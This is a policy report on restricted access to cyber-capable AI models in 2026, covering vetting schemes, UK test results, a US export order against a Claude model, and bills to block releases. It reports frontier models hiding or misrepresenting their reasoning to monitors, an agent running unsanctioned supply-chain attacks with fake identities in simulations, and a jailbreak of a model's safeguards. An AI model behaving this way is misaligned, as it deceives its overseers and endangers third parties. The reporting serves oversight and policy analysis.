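On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

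Anthropic withheld the model from public sale and gave it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers had a tool that could find the same flaws. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

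According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

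Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it wanted everyone to have models of that class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a less capable model first. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the next versions, Mythos 5 and 5.1, also went only to vetted organisations, and access was interrupted when the US government restricted exports of Mythos 5.

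### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its own scheme two months before Project Glasswing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), refusals meant to stop intruders had also hindered programmers trying to fix their own code, so the company decided to use a person's identity and record as extra evidence of a request's purpose.

In April OpenAI said it would extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions for the most thoroughly vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's short list and quoted OpenAI cyber researcher Fouad Matin as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

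The scheme is now part of a programme called Daybreak, and OpenAI describes three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it changes | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing: ordinary safeguards on all general models | Reviewing and patching one's own code |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not the strongest | Analysing malware, responding to a break-in, checking that a patch works |
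| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, plus specialised cyber models | Authorised test attacks, and proving that a flaw is exploitable |

OpenAI applies default safeguards to all users. It trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords, and runs classifiers that look for suspicious activity. An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must also be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on stricter login security, which includes a physical security key. The company Persona then checks the person's identity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this check covers a government ID, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the condition of the person's device.

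Applicants who pass the identity check may still be rejected, because OpenAI also considers their intended use and whether they can strengthen security more widely. Approved users still have to switch on the reduced refusals. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access.

OpenAI reviews organisations separately and may ask about their security expertise and intended work. The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Daybreak Red. OpenAI states that no purchase can guarantee access, so Malta's method of buying subscriptions for its residents would not get them into these tiers.

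### The hardware-key rule

Biometric Update reported that individual members had to use a hardware-backed key from 1 September 2026 to keep their access. OpenAI's help page later gave the deadline as 1 October. The key is a small device that stores a login secret nobody can copy. A thief who tricks a user into revealing a password cannot log in without the device.

This rule makes existing accounts much harder to steal, and the earlier calculation about the price of a new account left out theft. A basic key costs roughly $30, so the rule adds little to the price of an account. It does less to prevent lending, because the holder can log in and let somebody else type. It also does not help once malware controls a computer where the user is already logged in.

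Attackers can also steal API keys, as the hacktivist who used other customers' access to Claude did. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI guards against this by accepting API requests only from approved network addresses. A stolen key is then useless unless the attacker can also send requests from the victim's network.

The stricter login creates a risk for honest users too. Those who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get their account back, and OpenAI does not let its support staff bypass the rule. That risk is probably acceptable for a security professional who keeps a spare key, but the same login would be a poor requirement for a national chatbot, where thousands of people would lose their keys every year.

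### How the two schemes converged

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for approved organisations, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded the programme to three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work, and the original Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

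OpenAI moved the other way, at least for its strongest models. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which leaves the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A self-employed tester hired by a hospital to attack its network can apply for fewer refusals from the weaker GPT-6 Sol, but not from the Astra models. OpenAI has made exceptions for a few individuals and is working on extending Blue to Astra, but for now the thousands of people it invited in April still face the ordinary safeguards on those models.

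OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public and restricts only some of its uses, whereas Anthropic has withheld the Mythos models from the public. This difference matters for access guarantees because OpenAI's approach lets a pensioner and a bank use the same model on the same day, provided the safeguards work.

### What the British tests found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published the most detailed evidence of how dangerous these models could be. In April it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack runs from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged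 22 steps. No earlier model had completed the attack, and the next best model averaged 16 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones and was the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system.

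The institute then built a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. This took five months. The network followed many of the practices that experts recommend, and its builders had not planted a way in. Even so, both of OpenAI's newest models took it over every time they finished a run, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported in December:

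| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also behaved in ways the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and repairing their own tools.

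Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in a row are also statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. The models still have limits on real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges classed as hard on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult class.

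The low cost of these attacks may be the most worrying result for a universal access programme. At $168 each, attacks on 100 networks like Zero Energy would cost $16,800, which is less than many companies pay for one professional security test. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Altman estimates, one attack will cost about $17 by the end of 2027. Hardly anyone will then be unable to afford an attack, so preventing misuse will depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

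OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, which it defines as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The December test supports that rating, but it did not measure how hard it is for a member of the public to get past the safeguards. That difficulty matters more for a programme like Malta's, because its users will only have the ordinary version.

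### The case for a head start

The main argument for restriction is that defenders need time to repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws, and software makers can repair 2,000 a month. If its developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers can look for all 10,000. If software makers get access three months before everyone else, 4,000 are left at release, and after five months none are. If they repair the most dangerous flaws first, even a short head start prevents much of the harm.

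It also makes sense to risk delaying a model too long rather than releasing it too early, at least for a while, because a delay is reversible. A company can release the model next month, but nobody can recall 140,000 stolen political opinions or the medical records of a hospital's patients.

However, a repaired flaw protects people only after they install the update. A hospital that updates its machines once a year stays exposed until the next update, and the published repair shows attackers where to look. Glasswing's participants had found 10,000 flaws by June, but not all of them were repaired, and Axios reports that some security experts doubt whether many of the flaws that AI finds are new or easy to exploit. How much a head start helps would therefore depend on how quickly people install repairs, which is much harder to measure than the number of flaws found.

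A company that restricts its model also cannot give defenders a head start longer than its own lead over competitors. GPT-5.5 matched the restricted Mythos Preview on the institute's test within weeks. When the US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, it took over the same simulated network in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already taken over the network by then. Holding back a model is worthwhile if defenders work fast in the meantime, but permanent restrictions look much less attractive.

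### Who gets left out

The 200 organisations with access to Mythos are a tiny fraction of those that attackers might target, but many of them make widely used software, so their fixes also protect others. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village clinic gets the fix without needing access to Mythos. But every network also has its own passwords, permissions and custom programs, which Microsoft's updates don't correct. The clinic would need a model, or a person with a model, to examine those.

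OpenAI's partner programme tries to reach such places indirectly. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how approved security firms can build its cyber models into their products and services. The clinic then needs no verification of its own, and the model stays with people who know how to use it, but the clinic still needs money to pay the security firm. A government that wanted universal protection might do better to pay for that service than to give every clinic a less restricted model.

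Private companies also choose who gets access first, which is uncomfortable. JPMorganChase could examine its systems with Mythos Preview months before most rival banks. Four of the eleven named partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were also investors in Anthropic. Anthropic had good reasons to include them, since much of the world's computing runs on their products, but an organisation it left out had no independent body to complain to. Anthropic itself suggested that a third-party body with members from business and government might be best placed to run such projects in the medium term.

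Restriction also limits what the public can learn about a model. Thousands of researchers can test a publicly available model, and they often find weaknesses and abilities that its maker missed. If only 50 organisations have access, everyone else has to rely on the maker's announcements and on the few institutes it allows to test the model. The British tests partly make up for this, but the institute can test only what companies give it.

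OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that defenders should get access first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues for getting models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use AI on a large scale. The companies disagree mainly about how many defenders a vetting process can admit before it also admits an attacker. Neither has published the figures that would settle this, such as how often it has expelled a verified user for an attack.

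### Mistaken refusals and appeals

A verification scheme can wrongly exclude people by rejecting an honest applicant, or by approving the applicant but still blocking legitimate requests. OpenAI lets approved users ask its support staff to look at a clearly defensive task that the safeguards blocked. Rejected applicants have much less recourse. They may be able to try again, but support staff cannot override the result or tell them which check they failed.

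Daybreak's rules exclude some people. Those under 18 cannot join, so a 16-year-old in Malta can get free ChatGPT Plus but not Daybreak Blue. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and people without a government ID cannot complete the identity check. Young, self-taught researchers in poor countries have found many important flaws, but they may face several of these obstacles at once.

OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue members affected. The company apologised and accepted the blame, but the members had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI's help page does not give the number of people affected, and its guidance does not give a rate of mistaken rejections.

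Proper appeals would probably take little staff time. If 20,000 honest people applied and the check wrongly rejected 3% of them, 600 people would have reason to appeal. At an hour each, one reviewer could hear all the cases in about four months. Reviewers would have to withhold some details so that attackers could not learn how to pass, but they could at least tell an applicant that a document was unreadable or a name did not match. If a state ran the scheme as part of a guaranteed service, its courts might require a similar process anyway, as the American utility cases suggest.

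### GPT-Rosalind and biology

OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to vetted organisations. Most people would not miss it, because general models can explain how a vaccine works or help a pupil revise genetics. A guarantee of universal access could therefore leave out a specialised biology model with little loss.

A head start for defenders helps less in biology. Software makers can send a fix to a billion computers within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even in an emergency. However many partners had early access, they could not protect everyone against a new virus that quickly, so restrictions on the most dangerous help with biology may have to last much longer than those on help with hacking.

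Monitoring may work better, though. Someone with little training who wants to make a weapon probably needs answers to many questions. If each dangerous question has a 3% chance of triggering a review and the person asks 150 of them, the chance of at least one review is about 99%. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a trick that gets past the monitoring software once may work every time. Someone using a very capable model might also need to ask far fewer questions.

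Verifying users' identities makes this kind of monitoring much more effective, because it stops a person from spreading the 150 questions over 150 accounts. A would-be poisoner also needs materials and equipment, so governments can add checks on suppliers, such as companies that make DNA to order. Using a model to break into a network requires no comparable purchase that governments could check.

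### Models that stay inside the company

The schemes so far assume that a company will eventually let outsiders use its best model in some form. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that this is no longer certain. According to more than two dozen sources, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

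Their main worry was losing control of the models themselves. Sources told Mills that the strongest models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back.

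An identity check does not prevent this, because an honest user's agent can attack somebody on its own. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute ran simulations in which GPT-6 Astra had only been told to complete a cybersecurity test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model tried unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute had turned off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour, and the attacks affected nothing outside the simulations.

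Even if models do this very rarely, wide access can make incidents frequent. Suppose an agent does this once in a million tasks. A company that gives it to 50 partners, each running 1,000 tasks a day, can expect an incident about every three weeks. A country where 10 million people each run one task a day can expect ten incidents daily. Small releases are therefore useful for finding out how a model behaves, even when every user is trustworthy.

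Keeping a model inside the company is also dangerous. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no customer was involved. The company's staff would also have a tool that nobody else could use or examine, and their advantage over the public could grow without outsiders noticing. Mills describes a possible future in which companies keep the strongest models and sell products made with them, for instance in science and mathematics. The public might then get a new medicine that AI helped discover without getting access to the AI itself.

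### The newest model or a safe one later

If the public were guaranteed access to each new model on the day anyone got it, Anthropic could not have limited Mythos Preview on 7 April to 50 organisations that wanted to repair their software. It would have had to release the model to everyone or to nobody. It would probably have chosen nobody, so a rule meant to widen access would have left both defenders and the public worse off.

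A guarantee of "the newest model on general sale" is easier to reconcile with safety. A government could buy everyone GPT-6.2 Astra with its ordinary safeguards, while OpenAI let only approved organisations use it with fewer refusals. The government would have to be open that the guarantee covers the model but not every use of it. The remaining risk is that the safeguards fail, which could happen whether or not the government pays for the subscriptions.

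Rules about delays need more careful wording. A right to every model six months after its first release to partners would have let Project Glasswing begin, but it would have forced Anthropic to release Mythos Preview in October, whether or not it was ready. A right to the model "once it is safe" would let the company postpone release forever. It seems better to promise public access, by a fixed date, to a model with safeguards that is about as capable on ordinary tasks. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to publish its reasons and persuade a regulator to extend the date by, say, three months at a time.

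The guarantee also has to specify when the delay begins. If it begins when the first outside partner gets the model, a company can avoid it by having no outside partners. That would penalise projects like Glasswing and reward secrecy. The delay could instead begin when a company starts using a model widely in its own work, but the company would then have to report this to the regulator, which would need staff who could test the model. The guarantee's definition of "the best model" should also include models that are not on sale. Otherwise, if the leading companies stopped releasing their strongest models, a government could keep its promise while the public fell further behind.

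## The June 2026 order against foreign users of Claude

A government can also withdraw a model that the public already has. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new Claude models, one of which was on general sale. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

### From a voluntary preview to a binding order

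On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer would show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test. The order ruled out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing. It also required officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models "where appropriate", but gave nobody a right to enforce this in court.

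A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against being used for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026),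 an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. That evening Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day, after more than 18 days. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick described the intervening talks as work on Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

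Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to major new models, report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's final letter allows the department to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no process for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

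### The security case

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a way round Fable's safeguards, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

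The worry was reasonable in principle, because only the safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing Mythos's hacking skills, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used an earlier Claude model for espionage. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published that evaluation.

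Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the reported jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. The company later found that all eight other models it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the attack demonstration, so by that measure Fable provided no uplift. This is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration was harmless but weaker evidence about the technique, because an intelligence service might have got more from it than Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic also reports that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the emergency is hard to explain unless officials had further evidence that they kept secret.

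Excluding foreigners was a poor way to stop spies. Ordinary users such as a Canadian dentist would lose access, but a Chinese agency could still pay an American to lend an account or steal an API key. Rozenshtein adds that a control on the model's weights could have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

The dispute ended with a new classifier that checks everyone's requests, regardless of nationality, and passes blocked ones to Opus 4.8. Users don't have to prove their nationality, but the service is slightly worse for all of them because the classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

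### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A hosted service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which establishes citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off an American student in Paris while leaving a French engineer in Texas online, in breach of the order.

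Close monitoring also did not help Anthropic identify foreign users. Anthropic kept Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but a user's questions are not reliable evidence of nationality, since people who aren't French may also ask about French taxes.

Even a passport check would have misclassified some users, because the legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An Indian citizen with a green card could have kept using Fable, while one with a student visa could not. The table compares what different checks would have allowed on 12 June.

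| What the provider has verified | Whom it could safely keep serving | Who would lose access needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | Nobody | All US citizens and permanent residents |
| The customer's employer | Nobody, without checking each employee | Employees who are citizens or permanent residents |
| A US passport | Citizens who have one | Permanent residents and citizens without a passport |
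| Citizenship or immigration status | Citizens and permanent residents with papers | Those without papers |

Anthropic had chosen each organisation that used Mythos 5 (second row), but a bank or software company employs people of many nationalities. Lutnick exempted the foreign staff of approved organisations so that nobody had to check them one by one. Companies that build Claude into their own products pose a harder problem, because Anthropic may know the company but not its users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

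### What identity checks would have changed

If Anthropic had already known its users' legal status, some of them would have kept Fable. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 30 million of them are US citizens or permanent residents, and 20 million of that group have proved it. Under an order like Lutnick's, those 20 million would keep access, whereas everyone would lose it if the service had no proof of status. The other 10 million eligible users could try to prove their status over the following days, but roughly half of Americans have no valid passport, and an ordinary driving licence does not prove citizenship.

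The same records would make it easy to exclude the other 70 million. The provider could disable every foreign account, or only those of people from one country, within minutes. A proof of nationality that revealed no name would protect users' privacy, but the provider could use it to exclude them just as easily.

The June order might also have lasted longer if foreign users had been easy to exclude separately. Because Americans lost access too, many of them objected. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick what evidence he had and what criteria he would use to restore public access, and they mentioned the effect on users within the United States.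 Much of this pressure would probably have been missing if only foreigners had lost access. The way access returned is consistent with that. A set of American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating for its international Glasswing partners.

KYC might not have protected Americans' access for long. If Sacks's account is right, officials wanted Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it for everyone, and used export law, which restricts foreigners' access, only after that failed. A perfect nationality check would have let Anthropic obey the order while still selling Americans a model that officials considered unsafe. Officials might then have looked for another legal power to take it off the market.

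A programme that promises access without identity checks therefore runs the risk that restricting any group of users, even a small one, could shut down the service for everyone. That prospect may discourage a government from imposing a restriction if it does not want to harm its own citizens, but it gives no protection against a government that is willing to harm them.

### What a legal guarantee could have done

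Suppose Malta had promised its residents Fable 5 instead of ChatGPT Plus. On 13 June a resident could have complained to the Maltese authorities, and perhaps sued them, but Maltese law does not bind the US Commerce Department. A Maltese court would also have had little success in compelling Anthropic to provide the model, because its managers faced criminal penalties in the US if they disobeyed the order. The resident could realistically have won only a refund or a different service.

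A guarantor can prepare for this by arranging the different service in advance. Malta's programme offers a choice between OpenAI and Microsoft, but both companies are American, so one set of export controls could cover both. South Korea has more protection because Korean models must account for at least 80% of its service's usage. Spencer Fane recommends that business customers write into their contracts how quickly a supplier must move them to another model if a government order makes the first one unavailable. A state buying for its whole population could demand the same. Opus 4.8 stayed online in June, so a state could still have met a guarantee of "a capable model", although a guarantee of "the newest model" would have failed three days after the launch.

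Americans would have a stronger claim to access if Congress guaranteed it, because a federal statute can bind the Commerce Department. The statute would have to specify which law prevails when it conflicts with export controls, or a court might well defer to the security order. A guarantee from a single state would protect them much less, since federal law overrides state law. Foreigners abroad would have the weakest claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

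Users had no notice and no way to appeal. Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly common for chip sales to China, but that one this broad was unprecedented. Kessler told Congress that the letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

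One Fable customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Its best argument was that using a model over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department had taken that view of cloud software. The House also seems to have thought existing law left a gap, since it had passed the Remote Access Security Act to fill it. But Rozenshtein argues that export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might count. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never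 ruled on the question.

Future customers will find such cases difficult. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so they must argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A guarantee would help with the constitutional argument, because it would give users a claim to continued service like the one in the *Memphis Light* case. But the government could still act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards. If an American guarantee had been in force on 12 June, users would probably have received written reasons and a hearing within days, but Fable would have been switched off in the meantime.

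### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

The order affected more than the people who lost Fable for a few weeks. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that a small group of officials and companies increasingly decides who may use frontier AI, and treats the decision as a matter of national security. She accepts that the models deserve security attention and that tiers of access can be sensible. But she objects to tiers without published criteria or any recourse for people denied access, and expects them to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

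Hurel uses "fragmentation" to mean that every company and government sets its own terms, so "trusted partner" becomes a political label with no agreed technical meaning. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved a list of users for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a separate list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Hurel contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model, but on published legal grounds.

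The June order is the best evidence for her argument about exclusion, since allied countries lost access to a frontier model overnight without being accused of anything. She expects them to respond by building their own models or by adopting open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of the projects she lists started before June, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend. If the trend continues, American export controls on hosted models will provide less protection, because fewer people will depend on those models.

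Capture is the risk that a company negotiating alone with a government will shape its product to please that government. Anthropic's settlement is a plausible example, because the exact terms of its commitments are secret. Kessler also told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the executive order. Yet some of Anthropic's concessions, such as outside testing before release, would benefit the public even if nobody had threatened the company.

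Hurel wants companies and governments to agree on published criteria for reviewing a model and for naming trusted partners, with access limited in time and purpose. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft scale that could help. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A regulator would need to check such scores itself, because the companies have an interest in low ones. Published criteria would also make it harder to punish one company for a weakness that its competitors share, although a government could still claim to have secret evidence.

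### Bills to block a release

Congress is considering several ways to give such interventions a firmer legal basis. In July 2026, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, and notes that this raises a concern for businesses that rely on such a model. A Senate draft would add a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

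The three most serious proposals in early December were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

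It is unclear whether any of these bills would protect users' access. Approval before release would at least avoid a repeat of June, because people cannot build their work around a model they have never had. But a regulator also needs the power to withdraw a model if someone discovers a danger after release, and users need protection when it does. A bill could require the regulator to publish its reasons, keep an older model available where that is safe, and let both users and the company challenge the decision. It could also make emergency orders expire after 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its ban on Fable to a court by 26 June or let it lapse.

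## Openly downloadable models

A regulator cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies of it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June because it controlled access to the model, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep running them indefinitely without an account. Open-weight models are therefore the closest thing to universal access without identity checks, and they need no government programme.

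### Running a model privately

Someone who runs a model on their own computer avoids every control that depends on an operator, such as identity checks, account closures and monitoring for individually harmless questions that add up to a hacking attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) adds that the developer can no longer improve safeguards for everyone, because it cannot update copies people already have.

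Honest users benefit from the same independence. A hospital can analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company, and no provider can change or discontinue the model the hospital relies on. A country that runs its public chatbot from downloaded weights on its own computers could keep it running through an order like the one in June.

The strongest open models need expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It needs at least 217 GB of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), while an ordinary laptop has about 16 GB. Some open models can run on personal devices, but they are weaker. The hardware limit also becomes less restrictive over time. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within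 a year or less, according to its *Open-weight models*.

People without a powerful enough computer can rent chips by the hour, which takes some technical skill and leaves a billing record. Many instead use a host, a company that runs open models on its own machines and sells access to them. A host could filter answers, ban accounts and check identities as Anthropic does, and a government could require it to. Skilled attackers would avoid the rule by running the model themselves, and others would find a host abroad. The rule would mostly affect amateurs, as identity checks on closed models do.

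### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model whose scores an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. Estimates from 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index of AI capabilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from December 2025 for general ability and February 2026 for hacking. An earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The newest estimate, six to seven months for hacking, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

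| Published | Source | Open model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best models since January | General | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
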